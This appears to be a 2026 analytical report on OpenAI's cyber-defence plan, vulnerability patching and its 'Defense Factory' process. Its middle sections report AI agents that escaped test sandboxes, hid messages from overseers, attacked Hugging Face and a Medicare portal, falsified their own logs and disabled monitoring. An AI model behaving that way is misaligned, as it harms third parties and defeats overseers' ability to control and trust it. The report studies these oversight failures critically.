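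This case shows that a government team can use OpenAI's models to find serious flaws in a common product and get the maker to fix them. It doesn't show that the models gave defenders a head start. The case supports Anthropic's argument for limiting access to a short list about as well as it supports OpenAI's plan, because a few experts did the difficult work and everyone else could benefit by installing an update.

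The two EU results are encouraging but less complete. ENISA's four vulnerabilities all have fixes, but it is unclear how many institutions have installed them. In the larger review with CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, software maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84. So few false alarms would save maintainers a lot of work. However, confirmation doesn't mean the flaws were fixed, and the reviewers also used other companies' models, so the results aren't all due to OpenAI. The review tested source code, not running applications, according to a report cited in Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). Some of the confirmed flaws may be hard to exploit in practice.

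Finding more flaws also gives defenders more to repair. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities doubled in 2026. Half of those AI discovered could let an attacker remotely run code on someone else's machine, which makes them urgent to fix.

Many of the companies that small operators depend on are slow to patch. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) describes an ENISA report in which 45% of the IT service providers surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems. The survey was European, but the providers are similar to the companies OpenAI wants to use as intermediaries. If defenders lead by about half a year, a three-month delay uses up half of that lead. A better model for finding flaws would not help such a provider's customers much unless the provider also installed patches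 faster.

Even fast patching is sometimes too late. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites Google's estimate that attackers exploit a vulnerability, on average, seven days before it is disclosed, and so typically before a patch exists. In the MikroTrick case, attacks began at least a day before the fix.

Operators therefore also need ways to protect systems they cannot patch yet. In their August open letter, OpenAI and the other signatories advised operators to use other protections where a patch would interrupt an essential service, and to check that those protections work. They also recommended cheaper models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. A water utility that cannot yet patch its MikroTik router could block access to the router's SSH service from the internet, which should have stopped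 the attacks CERT Polska described. The utility's one IT employee could do that without an AI model if someone warned them that the router was exposed.

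## Whether OpenAI could secure its own models and systems

The plan's third pillar covers protecting OpenAI's models from thieves who want the weights, rivals who would copy a model, and employees who misuse their access. The fourth pillar covers customers. Neither deals with a model that breaks out of a test on its own. On May 12, thirteen days after OpenAI published the plan, an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line) in one of OpenAI's training runs left a note asking other agents for a missing file. These agents were not supposed to be able to contact one another. Two months later, hundreds of them took part in an attack on another company.

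### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around those limits. They used a shared internal service to leave each other messages, and by May 26 one of them had reached the internet. On July 4, the agents' heavy activity caused an outage of the service. OpenAI's security team fixed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The company then resumed its security tests, and by July 8 agents had set up a new message board.

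The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 11 and 12, they ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system.

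Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of machines that supported the company's virtual computers. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked.

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Some agents that found the board called the attack unethical and left.

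In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the test solutions. METR concluded that they had done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The attack could not have raised their scores. They could already produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. This is a problem for the plan's third pillar, which relies on records that investigators can use after an incident. The agents had found a way to make some of their own entries misleading, whereas an employee who wants to hide something usually has to get access to the logs first.

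METR's report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it contains little about OpenAI's defenses. The investigators did not cover the break-in at OpenAI's own cluster or the planned repairs, and they did not check OpenAI's account. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted. OpenAI used another outside adviser, CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of events. CrowdStrike had publicly supported TAC since April.

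### Warnings and missing safeguards

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems and disclosed it on July 16. Three days later, an alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity on its own network, and the company took another day to connect that activity to the attack.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) as a failure of security.

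For the test, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that block dangerous requests and used models that refused less, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. This was sensible, since testers can't measure a model's skill at tasks it refuses.

The lack of monitoring is harder to justify. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. A monitor that only raises an alarm would not have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company had by then used the incident to improve how its monitors recognize this kind of behavior.

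### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier incident, on June 19, became public only in September. An internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Nobody had asked it to test anyone's security. Like the July agents, it lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

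The agent read public and non-public files, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was not believed to have accessed personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the effect "relatively minor" because the portal held aggregated statistics (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026).

Both men were more concerned about the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the government released to parliament:

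| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing past training and test runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials hear of it |

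OpenAI failed to notice what had happened for the first eight weeks. The next four were worse, because it knew and had not told the agency that owned the vulnerable system. When it did write, it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, though it had announced a TAC partnership with Australia in July and so presumably had better contacts in Canberra. The Australian government was responsible for some of the delay, because it then took nine days to pass the news from the agency to the prime minister's office.

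In April, OpenAI asked governments and other labs to share information about threats faster. Its August contract requires organizations in TAC to report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI did not meet that standard when its own agent was the intruder. Albanese set up a taskforce to investigate, among other things, whether the breach broke Australian law.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

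Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety and security, and that its conduct is a "public nuisance" under state law because it puts infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

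California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). The importance of that number depends on what counts as an escape, since briefly connecting to a public website is much less serious than taking over another company's servers.

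OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Other labs do face the problem, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to act on what its own staff saw in May. The state can rely on OpenAI's published account to argue that it failed to act.

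The deception claim may be harder to prove, at least if the April plan is typical of OpenAI's promises. In the plan, OpenAI said it was "continuing to raise the security baseline" across its research systems, which could be true even if the baseline was still too low. No court had ruled on either claim by early December.

### What the incidents mean for the plan

None of these incidents happened through TAC. No approved member misused a model, no outsider stole one, and the agents were not following a criminal's orders. The incidents are therefore not evidence that OpenAI's vetting fails or that wider access leads to attacks. They are not evidence for Anthropic's short list either. OpenAI never meant to release the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, so even the strictest limit on customers would not have prevented it.

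OpenAI's argument for wide access depends on its ability to control powerful models. The plan's main rule is that more powerful or permissive models need stricter controls, but in July OpenAI broke that rule in its own laboratory. ChatGPT users faced classifiers and later review, while a more capable model with fewer refusals ran without the monitors that could have caught it.

The plan also relies on OpenAI noticing misuse after it has granted access. In both incidents OpenAI noticed late, even though it owned the machines the agents ran on and could read their reasoning. It will often know less about a TAC customer, especially one whose requests it does not store. But OpenAI's monitoring of customers was stronger than its monitoring of these tests, so the July failure doesn't show how quickly it would catch a malicious TAC customer.

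The attack also supports part of OpenAI's case, because it showed that AI agents can find and combine unknown flaws in a real company's systems, not only in simulated networks. In his August essay, Brockman cited the attack to argue that every company has serious hidden flaws, which defenders must find before attackers do. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew a similar conclusion and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

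OpenAI added Hugging Face to TAC after the attack. By the time the two companies were in contact, Hugging Face had begun using its own open-source models to contain and reconstruct the intrusion. This supports giving defenders AI tools, though not necessarily the restricted ones OpenAI offers through TAC.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the attack and barred its researchers from using it. It also stopped work on its research clusters in which its best models could run code or use the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company announced three larger changes:

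- It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- It required stronger isolation for any code that a model writes, and added barriers so that a single break-in would not open the way to the internet or to other internal networks.
- It required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts, they were expected to pause the activity.

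OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. The company also applied its strictest safeguards to Astra and its specialized security models, which brought its internal practice into line with the plan's main rule. In training, it began to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, since stuck agents had caused most of the trouble.

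These are serious measures, and delaying its own research was a bigger sacrifice than anything OpenAI had promised in April. But there is little outside evidence of how well they work. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This may not have been the same monitoring system, but a safeguard offers little protection against an agent that can turn it off. California cited the report in its lawsuit.

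### The October blueprint

OpenAI changed its position on several points, some in the August posts and others in the blueprint for cyber defenders it published on October 21.

| | April plan | August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to guard against | Thieves, copiers and insiders | Also the models themselves |
| Isolation | "Stronger segmentation", without details | Stronger isolation for code that models write, with barriers to the internet |
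| Monitoring of internal tests | Not mentioned | Required for tests with tools from the level of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Outside review | Stress tests, with Microsoft as the example | CrowdStrike advised on the July attack; METR and Redwood Research studied the agents |
| Defenders' lead | "Temporary" | A brief advantage that may not last |
| Pace | Equip defenders faster than attackers adapt | Equip defenders, and also pace the development of the strongest models |
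| Role of government | Share intelligence and help coordinate | Also take measures to pace development, with proposals to follow |

OpenAI's most important change was in its position on pace. In April, it argued only for speed. After the attack on Hugging Face, it wrote that it would slow the growth of its models' capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up, and the October blueprint extended this to the whole industry.

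OpenAI can hold both positions without contradicting itself, because a hospital or bank could keep using the current model while training of the next one is paused.

OpenAI's view of government also changed. The coordination it asked for in April depended on companies choosing to take part. In its August call for collective action, OpenAI asked every organization to raise its security standards "and meet them", but did not propose anyone to check that they did. Government measures can bind companies that would rather not cooperate. This matters because OpenAI left its own monitors off during a dangerous test that summer, and no outside rule seems to have stopped it.

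OpenAI has put off the proposals that will determine how far it has moved. A legal duty to monitor internal tests, or to notify an AI agent's victim within a few days, would address what went wrong in June and July. A general duty to have good security would add little, since OpenAI believed in July that it had tested its sandbox properly.

### The security sprints and the Defense Factory

OpenAI also set out to repair its own software. It wrote in the April plan that it was using its models to find flaws in its code and spot suspicious activity on its network. It later expanded this work greatly in a company-wide "code red" that brought together its security, research and product teams. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its core products, said the effort took priority over everything except work needed to keep the business running.

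This security sprint became the starting point for what OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* describes as a continuous process:

1. List every system and who is responsible for it.
2. Have AI agents search the systems for flaws.
3. Reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the system, to weed out false alarms.
4. Assign the flaw to the team that owns the system.
5. Patch it, deploy the patch and test the result.

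The second and third steps depend on AI, but much of the early difficulty was organizing the work. At first, people had to find the right team for each problem. After OpenAI made its records of services and their owners usable by agents, teams accepted 90.6% of the problems assigned to them. The agents' early severity ratings were too broad and varied with the instructions they received, so human reviewers had to check samples and correct the criteria. OpenAI also stopped sending out findings until it got better at removing duplicates.

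These details make the account more believable, because a company that only wanted to advertise its tools would probably have left them out. OpenAI also sensibly began with small batches and human review, and decided separately how much work the agents could do and what they were allowed to change.

The results are less clear. OpenAI resolved 53 serious problems on the first day, but that number means little without the total. OpenAI also charts five weeks of serious findings that its staff had marked as complete or resolved, but cautions that the fixes may not have been independently verified.

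That caveat matters because OpenAI lists unverified fixes among the common weaknesses of traditional security, and says the Defense Factory overcomes this weakness by independently retesting every deployed fix. The published count therefore leaves out a step that OpenAI itself considers necessary. It would be more useful to know what share of closed findings someone other than the original team had retested on the live system, and how many of those fixes had failed.

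In July, the agents combined flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about to escape a sandbox the company had tested, so even a perfect record of fixes would address only part of what went wrong. More scanning should leave fewer such flaws, but a more capable model may find those that remain. Monitoring and rules for stopping a test therefore matter at least as much as the number of patches, but OpenAI has published less about how well those safeguards work.
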